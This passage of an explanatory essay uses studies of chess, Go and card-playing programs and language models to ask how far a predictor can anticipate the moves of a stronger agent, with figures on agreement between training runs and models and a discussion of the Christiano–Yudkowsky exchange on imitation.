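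Agreement between the two programs rose as the new one trained, even though it was given no examples from the earlier one. It then plateaued at different levels for different stages of the game, which Tian and colleagues attribute to early moves being more ambiguous. Two programs can choose the same moves to save a threatened group of stones and still play different openings.

Human players have also moved towards the program's choices. Facebook AI Research (2019) ran ELF OpenGo on 87,000 professional games played between 1700 and 2018. The share of moves that matched the program's recommendations tended to rise over that period. For nearly all of that time, no strong Go program existed, and players improved by their own efforts and by studying one another. Agreement jumped in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and professionals could first study the moves of a program stronger than they were.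 Facebook AI Research cautions that the timing does not prove the programs caused the jump.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) directly compared learning from samples with self-play in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They took early versions of AlphaZero's chess network and chose groups of positions in which each version picked a later network's preferred move less than 20 percent of the time. They then trained the early version on the later network's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the others. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it agreed with the later network as often as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

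Both methods led to the same choices, and using samples was much faster. But self-play had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because the early version was learning to agree with its later self. A separate training run might have led to different choices.

### Equally strong programs with opposite preferences

Separate training runs of the same chess program sometimes learn different preferences. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point. They then examined its network's preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two main replies on the third move. Black can bring out a knight (the Berlin Defence) or move a pawn to a6, and many experts now consider the two equally good.

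| Training run | Probability of the knight move | Probability of the pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

In four of the six pairs of runs, the two runs have different favourite moves. Someone who used the first run to predict the second would have given the second run's favourite move a probability of 5.5 percent. A much weaker player who knew only that both moves were popular, and gave each a probability of 50 percent, would have predicted the second run better.

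More training would probably not have made the runs converge. McGrath and colleagues found that the preference appeared early and then persisted, and the formula for visit shares may explain why. If two moves have the same value Q, the formula multiplies the network's probability for each by the same factor, so the search trains the network on the preference it already had between them. Random variation early in training can make the network favour one move, and the search doesn't correct this later because the two moves are equally good.

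A careful predictor could use its own value estimates to find that the two moves are about equally good, and split its probability between them. This forecast would be reasonable, but the predictor still could not predict which move a particular stranger prefers.

### Agreement between language models

Language models provide a broader test, because different companies train them with different data and methods. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play 50 newly generated card games with betting and hidden information. In 25,489 cases, two or more models had to choose an action given exactly the same prompt.

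Models of similar ability made the same choices more often than other pairs did, even after the researchers controlled for which company had made them. Models from the same company were not detectably more likely to agree than models from different companies. This is good evidence for the reply, at least in these games.

Part of the explanation may be that stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer ways to differ. Shadarevian and colleagues worked out perfect play for 27 of the games and scored the models' decisions on 24 of these. In the easiest third of the games, 98 percent of the strongest group's decisions lost nothing against perfect play, compared with 89 percent of the weakest group's. In the hardest third, the figures were 93 and 69 percent.

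Agreement fell in harder games, even among the top six models. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed in a game with a known solution, both actions were optimal 83 percent of the time, so making either model smarter would not remove most of these disagreements.

One of the games shows that a model can work out perfect play and still not know what its opponent will do. The game has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The other player may then bet. In perfect play, that player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the holder of the queen. GPT-5.4 worked this out and folded. Meta's much weaker Llama 3.3 70B called every time. GPT-6 Astra had also worked out the perfect strategy, so it sometimes bluffed against Llama, and lost six chips each time.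 Astra came first in the tournament overall but scored 0.95 chips below the average model in this game.

Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against fixed programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. In five solved games, they scored the models from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 with it and 0.71 without it. (Scores above 1 reflect chance in the deals.) Both models could exploit these opponents almost fully, but only when told how the opponents played.

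### Learning to outplay weak players from their own games

Self-play gets its information from the rules. A predictor might also learn to predict a stronger agent from the games of weaker players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on written records of human chess games from Lichess. Each network learned to continue the record using only games by players rated below some limit, without access to the board or a statement of the rules.

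The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500, but only when the researchers made them choose their most probable continuation almost every time. When they drew moves at random from their full probabilities, they did not outplay the players they were trained on.

The mathematics explains the difference. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A network that fits the data perfectly learns the average,

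f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If R is the average reward that a set of probabilities earns over some fixed collection of positions, then

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ)

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so a network that draws its moves from f̄ does no better than the best of the players.

Choosing the most probable move works more like a vote. Suppose three players each find the right move 40 percent of the time, and each otherwise makes a mistake the other two never make. Averaged across the players, the right move has a probability of 40 percent and each mistake 20 percent, so a network that always plays the most probable move is right every time. If all three players made the same mistake instead, that mistake would have a probability of 60 percent and the network would be wrong every time.

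Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the network trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's top-rated move. The rate rose from 22.6 percent with random draws to 29.6 percent with near-certain choices. The network had never seen a game by Stockfish, so this is a real but modest improvement in matching a much stronger player without samples of its play. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers, which were trained on billions of Stockfish's evaluations, matched its top move in more than 60 percent of positions. The two studies used different positions, so the comparison is rough.

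The method stopped working at higher ratings, and the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found that the choices in its data were less varied. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. Removing errors can reveal what a group of players would do at their best, but it can't supply an idea that none of them has. Zhang and colleagues state that they offer no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

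*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this route "skill denoising" and adds two others, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". It studies all three with simulated experts who each know different things, and finds that varied data helps. Generalization would matter most for predicting a smarter agent, since the agent's best moves may be ones that no available teacher would have found.

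### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn to find a stronger player's moves. The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They looked in the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines its search chose from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. They then used each pattern to produce a group of related puzzles.

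The study had three phases.

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles from three or four groups. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.
2. The grandmasters saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it expected.
3. They tried new puzzles from the same groups.

All four players improved after studying AlphaZero's choices. Together they found its move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before studying and 24 of 51 (47 percent) afterwards. One player went from 0 out of 12 to 5, and another from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose in eight of the 13 groups of puzzles, stayed the same in three and fell in two.

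In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king. It then retreated the bishop to the same square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later for long-term gain. The grandmaster knew how to provoke a weakness but had not seen that this one would justify the sacrifice.

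This study used samples of the stronger agent, so it doesn't show that someone can predict such an agent without them. The first-phase scores aren't a clean test of prediction without samples either, because chess players had already studied AlphaZero's games for years. The puzzles were also unusually difficult, and the grandmasters would surely have matched AlphaZero more often in ordinary positions.

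Some of the improvement may not have come from understanding AlphaZero's ideas. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and Schut and colleagues accept that the second phase may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange-looking moves in general. They consider this less likely because grandmasters search for unusual ideas all the time. Even after studying the answers to similar puzzles, the four grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's choices.

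### Where good players converge

The reply works best when one move is clearly better than the rest. If a chess position has a single winning move and both players are strong enough to find it, either can predict that the other would play it, without having seen the other play. Competent players can do the same in noughts and crosses when one side has to block a line.

Even perfect players can differ when several moves are equally good. Noughts and crosses is a draw with correct play from any of the nine opening squares, so a complete knowledge of the game doesn't reveal where a perfect player will start. More generally, suppose a share s of positions have one best move and the rest have m equally good ones. If two perfect players always choose a best move, and choose independently and at random among equals, they will agree in

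s + (1 − s)/m

of positions. With one best move in 40 percent of positions and three in the others, this comes to 60 percent. Further thought can't raise the figure. A record of the other player's choices could, if that player has regular habits, and a record is what the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

The target's mistakes also limit agreement, because a predictor that has become stronger than its target will often find a better move than the one the target plays. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that it would be easier to build a program that could beat Honinbo Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master of Go, than one that imitated him so well that a scholar could not tell the difference. The imitator would have to play the moves Shusaku would have played, including those a stronger player would reject. Yudkowsky compared this to a person who is far smarter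 than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

Shusaku played his most famous move, the "ear-reddening" move, at 17 against an established master. Facebook AI Research reports that its Go program, ELF OpenGo, rated a different move as best with high confidence. The program would probably have beaten Shusaku easily, but it would not have predicted this move.

Yudkowsky's argument is about exact imitation, but a forecast can often be useful without being exact. Narrowing a stronger player's choice from 30 moves to three good ones may be enough for someone preparing to play against it. The forecast would be less useful if the three moves had very different consequences for someone else. For example, two investments could be equally profitable for a company, but only one of them would close the local factory.

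The players in these studies also share the rules and the aim of winning. A predictor that improved its reasoning without learning what an outside agent wanted or knew might reason well from wrong assumptions about that agent.

Where the reply succeeds, it is consistent with the Deep Blue argument that anyone who could predict the program's every move could play as well as it did. The predictor finds the agent's moves because it has become able to play them. In the hope, based on AlphaGo Zero, that a predictor could foresee an agent "smarter than itself", "itself" can mean the predictor before training or the predictor when it makes the forecast. Self-improvement can let a predictor foresee many choices of an agent that was once far ahead of it, but it gives much less reason to expect exact forecasts of an agent that is still far ahead.

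A predictor may never catch up with the agent, either because its own capacity is limited or because the agent is improving too. If people relied on a separate AI system that had caught up, that system would be as capable as the agent they wanted to predict, and they would have the same difficulty predicting it.
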